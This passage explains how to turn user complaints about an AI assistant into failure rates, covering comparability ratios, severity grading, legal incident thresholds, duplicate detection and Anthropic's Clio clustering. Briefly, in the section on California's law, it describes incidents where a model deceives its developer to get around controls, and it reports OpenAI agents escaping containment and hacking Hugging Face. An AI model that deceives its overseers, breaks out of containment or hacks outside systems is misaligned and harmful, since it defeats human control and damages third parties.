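If a source publishes only category totals, a reader can still work out a range for the number of distinct complaints. Gan and colleagues list 29 complaints about incorrect information and 19 about outdated information. The two categories together cover at least 29 complaints, if every outdated answer was also labeled incorrect, and at most 48, if none was. The invented company can get an exact count by storing every label and counting once each complaint that has at least one relevant label.

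### Double coding

Sometimes the company can't make its definitions match, because changing the gate's definition would break the comparison with earlier releases, and changing the complaint category would break a trend that the support team relies on. Running one fixed grader on test answers and real conversations avoids the problem, but many complaints arrive without a conversation for the grader to read. The company can still classify the same complaints under both definitions, which is called double coding, and measure how much the counts differ.

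The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 is a good model for checking whether a complaint category and a test measure the same thing. Anderson and colleagues took 1,852,671 US deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes. They used ICD-10 versions of the coding software to reclassify most of them. For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio by dividing the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9.

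The number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell from 72,371 to 50,526, a ratio of 0.6982, even though the deaths themselves were the same. Pneumonia is often the last stage of another illness, and under ICD-10, coders choose the other illness as the cause of death in many more cases.

Without that ratio, US deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have appeared to fall by 30.7% in a year, from 91,871 in 1998, under ICD-9, to 63,686 in 1999, under ICD-10. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the preliminary ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%. *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the final ratio as 0.6974, almost the same.

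A ratio compares totals, so it can't show which records moved. Cancer of the kidney had exactly 9,521 deaths under both revisions, for a ratio of 1.0000. But the standard error that Anderson and colleagues report implies that about 220 deaths left the category and about 220 others entered it.

### A ratio for made-up facts

The company now tries this on a random sample of 500 complaints. Its labeler classifies each one twice, first with the complaint scheme and then with the gate's definition of fabricated facts. The labeler puts 60 complaints under "made-up facts" in the first pass and finds 45 that meet the gate's definition in the second. Suppose 40 complaints are in both groups.

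| | Meets the gate's definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed under "made-up facts" | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Filed elsewhere | 5 | 435 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. The 20 complaints that drop out are about things like the restaurant's opening hours. The 5 that come in had been labeled "bad links and sources" because the users complained about a dead link and the labeler didn't consider that the article might never have existed.

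Applying the ratio to all 1,250 complaints under "made-up facts" gives about 938, or 9.4 per 100,000 conversations instead of 12.5. This adjusts only for the definition, not for the labeler's mistakes or the gate metric's different denominator.

The ratio is also imprecise. With the overlap in the table, its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.89, or from about 760 to 1,110 complaints. Anderson and colleagues had a similar case in infant deaths from spina bifida, where 32 deaths became 24, also a ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.90. They generally didn't publish a ratio if either count was below 20, and the company would be wise to adopt a similar rule for its rarer categories.

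A ratio can also go out of date even if neither definition changes, because it depends on the mix of records. ICD-9 classified terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while ICD-10 classifies them as Alzheimer's disease. The ratio for Alzheimer's was 1.55 for deaths in 1996. Doctors then wrote these vaguer terms on more and more death certificates, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was probably at least 1.69 for 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The company would have the same problem if a faulty business directory caused a wave of complaints about opening hours. The "made-up facts" category would grow, but few of the new complaints would meet the gate's definition, so the ratio of 0.75 would be too high.

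For the same reason, an overall ratio may be wrong for a particular group. CDC warns against applying its ratios to age, race or sex groups, whose mix of causes may differ. For influenza and pneumonia, the preliminary ratio was 0.70 across all ages but 0.76 among infants. Lawyers who use the assistant probably complain about invented court cases more than about restaurants, so the company shouldn't apply 0.75 to their complaints without checking.

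The ratio applies only to the two sets of instructions and the labeler that produced it. If the company rewrites either definition, changes a borderline rule or switches labeling models, it needs to double-code a new sample.

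## Grading how serious a complaint is

Complaints about an invented poem and an invented drug dose can both meet the definition of a fabricated fact but differ greatly in seriousness. The company therefore wants to give each complaint a severity grade, which ranks how bad the failure was. But "how bad" can refer to the answer itself, the harm that followed, or how soon someone at the company must act.

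### "Severe" and "serious" in drug safety

Drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on definitions that distinguish "severe" from "serious". FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US version of a guideline known as ICH E2A, uses "severe" for the intensity of an event and "serious" for its outcome. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, puts them at risk of dying, requires a hospital stay or prolongs one, causes a lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. A severe headache is usually not serious, but a mild heart attack is if it puts someone in the hospital. Doctors can also use their judgment to classify other important events as serious.

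"At risk of dying" means at risk during the event, so a reaction that might have killed the patient if it had been worse doesn't qualify.

A separate rule determines how quickly a drug reaction must be reported. During clinical trials, a drug company has 7 days to notify regulators of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction and 15 days for other unexpected serious reactions. A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity doesn't match the product's documentation. Even a very harmful reaction ordinarily needs no rapid report if the documentation already describes it, unless it becomes markedly more frequent.

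### Dangerous answers and costly ones

A test's grader reads answers that nobody will act on, so it can only judge the answer. Users often write about what happened next. The two can point in opposite directions:

| What the assistant said | What happened | Grade for the answer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toddler can safely take an adult dose of a painkiller | The parent asked a pharmacist first and didn't give it | Severe | None |
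| A flight leaves at 9:40, when it leaves at 9:30 | The user missed the flight and a job interview | Minor | Considerable |

A labeler who grades by consequences would rank the flight complaint above the painkiller complaint, while a test's grader would rank them the other way because the painkiller answer was more dangerous. If the company compared "severe" complaints with "severe" test failures, it would be comparing the harm users happened to suffer with the danger of the model's answers.

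The company should store three fields for each complaint: a grade for the answer, the harm the user reports, and the urgency. Only the grade can match a gate metric. The labeler and the grader might both call an answer severe if a reasonable person who acted on it could die, be injured or lose a large sum of money. If 6 of the 60 failed test answers meet that rule, the test's severe-failure rate is 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. If a complaint doesn't include the answer, the labeler may have to leave the grade blank.

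### A harm scale with nine levels

Hospitals have graded harm this way for decades. The index from NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors, has nine categories. The right-hand column of the table applies each category to an AI assistant that invents a drug dose.

| Category | Definition, shortened | The assistant's invented dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | An update lets the assistant suggest doses without checking a source |
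| B | An error that didn't reach the patient | It invents a dose in a pre-release test |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | A user takes the dose and is fine |
| D | Needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A nurse watches the user overnight |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | The user needs treatment for vomiting |
| F | Temporary harm that needed a hospital stay or a longer one | The user spends three days in the hospital |
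| G | Permanent harm | The user's liver never fully recovers |
| H | Needed intervention to sustain life | The user needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | The user dies |

The assistant could give the same answer in every row from B to I. A failed test answer can't be graded higher than B, however dangerous it is, because no user received it. Complaints from people who used the answer are graded C or higher. Test failures and complaints therefore can't be compared on a harm scale.

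The order of the categories also depends partly on the treatment that the patient needed, not only on the harm. H ranks above G, even though a patient in H may recover completely and one in G never does. The index defines harm as impairment of the body or mind, or pain, which leaves out the missed flight. A company that borrows the index would have to add levels for lost money and lost work.

Categories E, F, G and I cover errors that "may have contributed to" the harm, so the grader doesn't need proof of the cause. This suits complaints because the company already records causes in a separate field, so it can enter "your advice put me in the hospital" as reported harm immediately.

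### Legal thresholds

Some failures start a legal deadline. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the European Union's AI Act as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
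- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain systems that identify people by their biometric data, to report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the deadlines for these models.

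| Outcome | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Reporting deadlines reflect how urgent an incident is rather than how serious it is. A provider has to report a disrupted power grid sooner than a death, perhaps because authorities can still limit the damage from a failing grid.

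The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on reporting, gave August 2026 as the starting date of the duty for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. The duty will probably apply to few systems until those rules take effect. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) point out that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined.

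California's threshold is much higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, developers of the largest models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
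- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Only the fourth kind of incident can consist of the model's behavior alone, without any injury or damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

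*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said the event didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. In November 2026, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but the recommendation has not become law.

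A hospital stay after a patient took a dose the model made up would be serious under the drug-safety definition. It might also be serious under the AI Act, if the system is high-risk and the harm to health is serious enough. It would not be a critical safety incident in California. The company can't use any of these thresholds as its own definition of "severe", but its labeler should send every complaint that mentions death, injury or a break-in to a person the same day.

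### How OpenAI graded sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a detailed example of grading answers instead of outcomes. OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the answers it does and doesn't want from the model. They cover suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and emergencies such as psychosis and mania. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the models' answers.

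OpenAI estimated how common these conversations are, then evaluated an October 2025 update to GPT-5 using real traffic, automated tests, and clinicians' ratings of answers.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Real traffic: fall in undesired answers since August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
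| Automated test: acceptable answers, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Clinicians: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Answers that clinicians rated | 677 | 630 | 507 |

The first two rows describe what users write, so 0.15% is not a failure rate. The suicide figures also aren't fully comparable, because the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. OpenAI says that these are initial estimates, that small differences in method can change them considerably, and that the categories overlap.

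The gap between the clinicians' 39% and the 65% from real traffic doesn't support any conclusion, because the baselines differ. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the traffic figures use August's GPT-5 as the baseline.

The automated tests and the traffic figures share a baseline. On the test for psychosis and mania, unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in traffic. So the size of an improvement on a test doesn't reliably predict the size of the improvement in real use.

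The error rates carry over even less, because OpenAI picked hard cases, as it did for its factuality test, and warns that the rates do not represent average traffic. The 8% is therefore not a rate for everyday conversations about mental health.

It is also unclear how bad an answer had to be to fail. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the blog post appear to give the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance. The addendum describes the scores as the share of answers without content that OpenAI's policies disallow, while the blog post describes them as the share that complied with the behavior OpenAI wants. A cold, unhelpful reply to someone in distress could pass the first standard and fail the second.

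The severity of an answer can depend on text that the user didn't attach to the complaint. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes requests that look harmless without the messages before them, which are sometimes in a different conversation. ChatGPT now keeps short notes about earlier warning signs for a limited time, for use in rare, high-risk cases. OpenAI says safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others on hard tests that each used one long conversation. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate could be large or small.

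### How well raters agree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings. OpenAI calls this reliability fair, but the clinicians only had to decide whether an answer was desirable or undesirable, and some of their agreement would have come from chance.

How much of the clinicians' agreement could be due to chance depends on how often they chose each option, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they call half of the answers undesirable, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the reported range of agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.42 to 0.54. If they call only 20% undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. The two people who sorted app reviews for Nowak and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77.

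A scale with more levels gives raters more ways to disagree. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) describes a study of the nine-category index and notes that raters could see some categories as substantially similar. The researchers invited contacts at 550 users of an error database to grade the same 27 written scenarios, and randomly assigned them to use the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computer program.

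The invented company could copy that design with little effort by writing 30 complaints, including the painkiller and the missed flight, and having every rater grade them before starting on real ones. If raters keep confusing two neighboring levels, the company should merge them or rewrite the rule. At least for calculating a rate, three levels that raters apply consistently are more useful than nine that they don't. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that inconsistent severity classifications have long made it hard to compare medication-error rates between institutions.

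### Totals, weights and separate rates

Suppose the company files 160 complaints under bad medical advice in each of two weeks, and each week has 10 million conversations. Of these complaints, 8 are about severe answers in the first week and 24 in the second. A severity-weighted sum counts each severe complaint several times and every other complaint once.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
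| All complaints | 160 | 160 | None |
| Severe complaints | 8 | 24 | Tripled |
| Other complaints | 152 | 136 | Down 11% |
| Weighted sum, severe counts 3 times | 176 | 208 | Up 18% |
| Weighted sum, severe counts 10 times | 232 | 376 | Up 62% |
| Weighted sum, severe counts 100 times | 952 | 2,536 | Up 166% |

The total doesn't show the change at all. The weighted sums all show that something got worse, but the size of the increase depends mostly on a number someone at the company picked. A sum of 376 could also come from 376 trivial complaints and no severe ones.

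Weights are useful because the company can't fix everything at once, and managers who refuse to write weights down will still apply them in their heads, probably differently each week. But the choice of weight can decide the ranking. Suppose a second category has 5 severe complaints and 300 others. If a severe complaint counts 5 times, this category scores 325 and medical advice in week 2 scores 256. If it counts 10 times, medical advice leads by 376 to 350. The order switches at a weight of about 8.6, and it would be hard to find evidence for choosing 10 over 8. The medication index avoids this problem by using letters, which rank the levels without specifying how far apart they are.

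A single score could hide the mixed results of OpenAI's October 2025 update. The automated mental health score improved from 0.273 to 0.926, but the hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, rose slightly from 0.49 to 0.52. To combine the two, OpenAI would have had to decide how many wrong trivia answers are as serious as one bad reply to a person with delusions.

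The company should therefore report a separate rate for each severity level. In this example, severe complaints rose from 0.08 to 0.24 per 100,000 conversations. The company should use weights only to decide what to work on first, keep them fixed between releases, and publish the unweighted counts beside any weighted sum.

Separate rates involve small counts, which vary by chance. If each of the 32 severe complaints had been equally likely to arrive in either week, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But that calculation assumes the complaints are independent. If 15 of the 24 came from people who had seen the same alarming screenshot, the number of severe answers may not have risen.

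## Duplicate reports and what should be counted

If those 15 complaints were all about one dangerous answer, the 24 severe complaints in week 2 would describe at most 10 such answers, compared with up to 8 in week 1. The company would then see severe failures triple if it counted complaints, but might see little change if it counted distinct answers.

### Reports, people, episodes and faults

A report is one text that the company receives, and one person may send several. An episode is one occasion when one user encountered a failure, however many reports describe it. A fault is the defect behind the failure, such as a bug in the software, and it can cause any number of episodes.

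Suppose a broken search tool makes the assistant invent court cases. A lawyer gets an invented case on Monday, writes to support and posts about it on a forum. On Thursday she gets another and fills in the feedback form. A student gets one on Friday and fills in the same form.

| Unit | Number in this example | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4 | The support team's workload |
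| People reporting | 2 | Share of trial users who met a failure |
| Episodes | 3 | Share of test answers that failed |
| Faults | 1 | List of bugs still open at release |

The company's 3% is comparable with a count of episodes, because its grader would have marked every failed answer even if a single fault had caused them all. Checking a release gate that forbids open bugs of a certain kind requires a list of faults instead, with the broken search tool listed once.

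Counting the wrong unit can make a rate too high or too low. If the lawyer sends five reports about Monday's court case and the company counts five failures, its count is four too high. If a thousand users each get one invented case and the company merges their reports into one bug, the rate for 10 million conversations drops from 10 per 100,000 to 0.01. Anthropic traced a high volume of Claude Code complaints to three changes, but the number of changes doesn't show how many people had a bad session.

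### Two meanings of "duplicate"

Drug regulators and software developers have both worked on duplicate reports for decades, but they define them differently. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) define duplicates as unlinked reports of the same case, meaning one patient's adverse event at a certain time, which is close to an episode. In software, two reports are usually duplicates if they stem from the same fault. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* that some of these duplicates describe different failures.

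The difference matters most for automatic crash reports. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 72% of crash reports for the IntelliJ Platform, which is used to build programming tools, were duplicates. Many of those were presumably separate crashes on separate computers, so a developer who wants a crash rate should count them.

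Anthropic also checks its public issue tracker for Claude Code for reports of the same fault. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude researched and wrote, describes a language model that checks each new issue for duplicates and a program that closes suspected duplicates after three days unless the person who opened the issue objects. By March 14, 2026, 10,069 of 26,792 closed issues had the duplicate label. The analysis didn't measure how many labels were correct, but even correct labels could hide thousands of separate episodes. Another program locks closed issues after a week, so a user who still has the bug may open a new issue.

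GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a preview feature, available since June 2026, that shows users up to three possible duplicates while they are still writing a report. If some users then decide not to submit their reports, the number of reports falls even though the software fails just as often.

### Finding duplicates step by step

The company's 10,000 reports form almost 50 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A first step, called blocking, removes most of these pairs with a rule that takes little compute. VigiMatch, the program that finds duplicates in the World Health Organization's drug-safety database, compares two reports only if they share a drug and a broad class of medical problem. The company could compare only reports that share a category, an account or a conversation link. The 1,250 reports under "made-up facts" alone form 780,625 pairs. The rule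 should err toward keeping pairs, because later steps can't recover the ones it discards.

Next, a program compares the text and metadata of each remaining pair. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes several ways to use language models for this. A model can convert each record into a list of numbers once, and the program can then store the lists and compare them with little computing. A model can also read both records together, which takes more computing because it has to process every pair.

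Similar text is good evidence that two reports describe the same fault. On bug reports from the Eclipse project, the best tool that Zhang and colleagues tested placed the right match in its top ten for 72% of duplicates. Removing the descriptions lowered this to 57%, while removing the product, component or priority instead lowered it by at most about 3 percentage points. Similar text is less reliable evidence that two reports describe the same episode, since a thousand users with the same problem will write much the same thing. A shared account, time or conversation link is better evidence of that.

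The program then scores the pair. In probabilistic record linkage, which Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969, each field gets a match weight based on m, the probability that two reports of the same episode agree on that field, and u, the probability that two reports of different episodes agree on it.

Weight if the field agrees: log₂(m ÷ u)

Weight if it differs: log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

The program adds the weights, which assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the reports match. Suppose it compares a support ticket with a forum post, using invented probabilities.

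| Field | Result | m | u | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the invented court case | Same | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.8 |
| Day of the failure | Same | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Type of device | Different | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Account | Missing from the post | | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 360 | +8.5 |

Duplicates are rare, so even a factor of 360 can leave a pair unlikely to be one. If 1 in 2,000 candidate pairs is a real duplicate, the odds start at 1 to 1,999, and the factor of 360 raises this pair's chance to only 15%. If the device had matched too, the chance would be 77%.

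Most of the score comes from the name of the court case, on the assumption that unrelated users would hardly ever report the same one. But a model can give many users the same false answer. If u for the name were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the chance that the reports are duplicates would be only about 3%, even if the device also matched.

The company also has to choose thresholds. It might merge pairs above 90%, leave those below 20% separate and have a person read the rest. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) describes manual review as the method for cases where automatic methods are inconclusive. Thresholds also need occasional checks. An early method of setting vigiMatch's threshold from the data was unstable, and the threshold tended to rise over time.

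Finally, the program turns linked pairs into groups. Suppose the lawyer's ticket matches her forum post, and the post matches a ticket from another lawyer who quoted it. If the program joins all reports connected by a chain of links, it merges two people's episodes. To count duplicates, Barrett and colleagues formed a group only if every report in it matched every other. This stricter rule keeps the two lawyers' tickets in separate groups, but it can split reports of the same episode when one is too short on detail to match the others. Clustering by topic can't replace this step because it groups reports of similar episodes without showing that they describe the same one.

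### How accurate the methods are

The World Health Organization's database held 44 million reports in January 2026. Barrett and colleagues compared vigiMatch2017, the duplicate-detection model in routine use, with a new version trained on more examples. They fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100 pairs as duplicates, which took more than 20 billion pairs for drugs. A doctor then judged the flagged pairs. They measured recall separately, on lists of known duplicates.

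| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| vigiMatch2017, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| vigiMatch2025, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| vigiMatch2025, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

With only 100 flagged pairs per model, chance could explain part of the rise from 41% to 54%, but the new drug model had higher recall on every list. Some known duplicates were impossible to recognize because the shared database leaves out details that national regulators have.

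The old version's worst errors came from merging too many reports. In one African country it would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363, yet none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor checked was a real duplicate. It used worldwide frequencies to decide which matches were surprising, so it treated a match on a drug that was common in that country but rare elsewhere as strong evidence of a duplicate. The new version uses each country's own frequencies and would have left 18,756 reports. Six of its 15 sampled pairs were real duplicates. The company should similarly estimate u separately for each language and category, and re-estimate it when a new fault appears.

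How well tools detect duplicate bug reports also depends on the age of the data. Zhang and colleagues ran three tools on Mozilla and Eclipse reports from 2012–2014 and from 2018–2020. Accuracy differed significantly between the periods in five of the six comparisons, so a tool's published score may not apply to this year's complaints. On recent data from six projects, a method about a decade old beat newer deep-learning tools in most cases. The best tools put the right match among their first five suggestions for only 40% to 60% of duplicates.

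Language models have since done much better on some matching tasks. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) matched bugs that AI agents had found with bugs that developers later fixed. A filter that took little compute kept 2.7% of 17,177 pairs, including all 67 true matches, and a language model then judged the pairs it kept with 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall. Each record included a description, a code snippet and line numbers, which complaints about an assistant rarely have. The model also had to decide whether fixing one bug would fix the other, so it was matching faults. The same instructions would merge the lawyer's and the student's episodes.

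The advantage of language models seems largest when records are hard to compare. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares EnsembleLink, a method based on language models, with the probabilistic tools Splink and fastLink. On voter records with changed addresses, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 97.5, 97.4 and 96.7. On difficult record pairs from five domains, EnsembleLink scored 83.2, while the other two scored 66.3 and 64.8. Complaints are probably more like the difficult pairs, since users describe the same event in very different words.

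Giving a model more examples doesn't always help it identify duplicate reports. Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, asked ten models to find duplicates among 75 firmware bugs. Adding confirmed duplicates from an older tracker as examples generally led to more false alarms. However, the test set had only two known duplicate pairs. The researchers found both by checking what the models flagged, so they would have overlooked any duplicate that every model missed.

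### Templates, repeat posts and shared conversations

Reports of different episodes look identical when people copy the same template. If 300 subscribers paste a forum user's complaint about usage limits into the feedback form, the matching text shows only that they used the same template. Vaccination campaigns create a similar problem because many similar people get the same vaccine at about the same time, so their reports look alike. Barrett and colleagues left out COVID-19 vaccine reports, partly because of their unusual patterns, so their 92% precision figure doesn't cover the largest such campaign.

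The company should count one episode per account for these 300 reports, unless a user describes several occasions. But some people may have pasted the text to show support without having hit the limit themselves. Marking the copies as template complaints lets the company calculate the rate with and without them.

One user writing through three channels creates the opposite problem, because a single episode produces three different texts. The support ticket may be polite and detailed, the form comment four words long, and the forum post furious and anonymous. The company can link the ticket and the form comment through the user's account. It can link the forum post only if the post contains a distinctive detail, such as the name of the court case. Otherwise, it has to accept an occasional double count. Reports from the same account may also describe separate episodes, since the lawyer in the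 earlier example met the failure twice, so the account alone isn't enough to merge them.

Two users may also complain about the same conversation after the first shares a link to it. The company should count one episode, because the model gave one bad answer and a test's grader would have marked it once. It should still include the second user in the number of people reporting. If that user tries the same prompt and gets another invented case, that counts as a second episode.

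### From 10,000 reports to 8,000 episodes

The invented company applies these rules to its first week of complaints.

| Reports in the group | Groups (episodes) | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 250 | 750 |
| 4 or more | 150 | 950 |
| Total | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The overall complaint rate falls from 100 reports to 80 episodes per 100,000 conversations.

The 8,000 is an estimate, because some merges are wrong and the program misses some duplicates. If the company's merges were only as accurate as vigiMatch2025's for drugs, 54% of the 2,000 removals, or 1,080, would be correct. If those 1,080 were 86% of the real duplicates, there would be about 8,740 episodes, and if they were only 40%, there would be about 7,300. This calculation is rough because it applies accuracy rates for pairs to whole groups. The company should be able to do better, because it has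 account and conversation data that the drug database lacks, but it would need to check a sample of its own merges to find out.

The amount of duplication also varies. In the six software projects that Zhang and colleagues studied, the share of duplicates ranged from 2.7% to 10.4%, and the largest group of reports about one bug contained 6 reports in one project and 151 in another. Suppose duplication varies even more across the company's three largest categories, perhaps because subscribers who hit a usage limit often ask support for a refund and then also complain in public. For simplicity, each report here has one category.

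| Category | Reports | Episodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| My usage limit ran out | 2,000 | 900 | 55% |
| Made-up facts | 1,250 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Ignored my instructions | 1,200 | 1,120 | 7% |
| Everything else | 5,550 | 4,980 | 10% |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20% |

Removing duplicates reverses the order of the top three categories. Usage limits drop from first to third, and ignored instructions move from third to first. Cutting every category by the overall 20% would have left the order unchanged. The made-up facts category happens to shrink by exactly 20%, from 12.5 reports to 10 episodes per 100,000 conversations. The support team still has to answer all 2,000 messages about usage limits, so the original order remains the right one for planning its work.

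## Grouping conversations without exposing users

The 8,000 episodes come only from users who complained. Other users who got an invented court case may have believed it or given up, and the only evidence of those failures is in the company's 10 million conversations. A person reading one conversation a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read them all.

Reading users' conversations would also be intrusive, since people tell an assistant about their illnesses, debts and employers. Developers therefore limit which staff can open conversations, and this limit slowed Anthropic's search for the faults of August 2025. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to deal with both problems. Language models read the conversations, and staff see only short descriptions of large groups of them.

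### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts by extracting facets, which are single attributes of a conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or the user's request. An ordinary program can count the turns. A small language model summarizes the request in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names and other proper nouns.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It picks k centers, assigns every summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k, because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

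Next, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description that fit the first set but not the second.

A run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio groups them into broader categories over several rounds until a few dozen remain. One user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the conversation under "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". Two levels up, the category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", a label so broad that it could describe almost any conversation.

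Finally, a model rates the privacy of each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (contains no identifying details). A 3 is acceptable and means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that the model flags as containing private information.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so the invented company could process a week of its conversations for about $4,900 at 2024 prices.

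The company would need to cluster conversations by a facet that describes what went wrong in the answer. If it clustered them by the user's request, a conversation in which the model invented a court case would end up among ordinary requests for legal research. The company should also merge duplicate complaints before this step, because a summary without proper nouns omits the name of the court case that would link them.

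Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees using Clio to study general usage have no access to raw conversations. When investigating abuse, however, Anthropic skips the minimum group sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

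To test the whole process, the researchers chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio formed its small clusters without help, and the researchers then gave it the 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to one. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set, about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues suspect the drop is partly due to overlap between the topics and Claude's reluctance to write or handle such material.

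The 94% accuracy figure applies to topics, and comes from a test on model-written conversations with the correct list of topics supplied. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing these accuracy figures for facets about the model's behavior or the user's feelings, which the 2024 tests didn't validate. A facet about what went wrong in an answer describes the model's behavior, so the company would need to run its own test of that facet.

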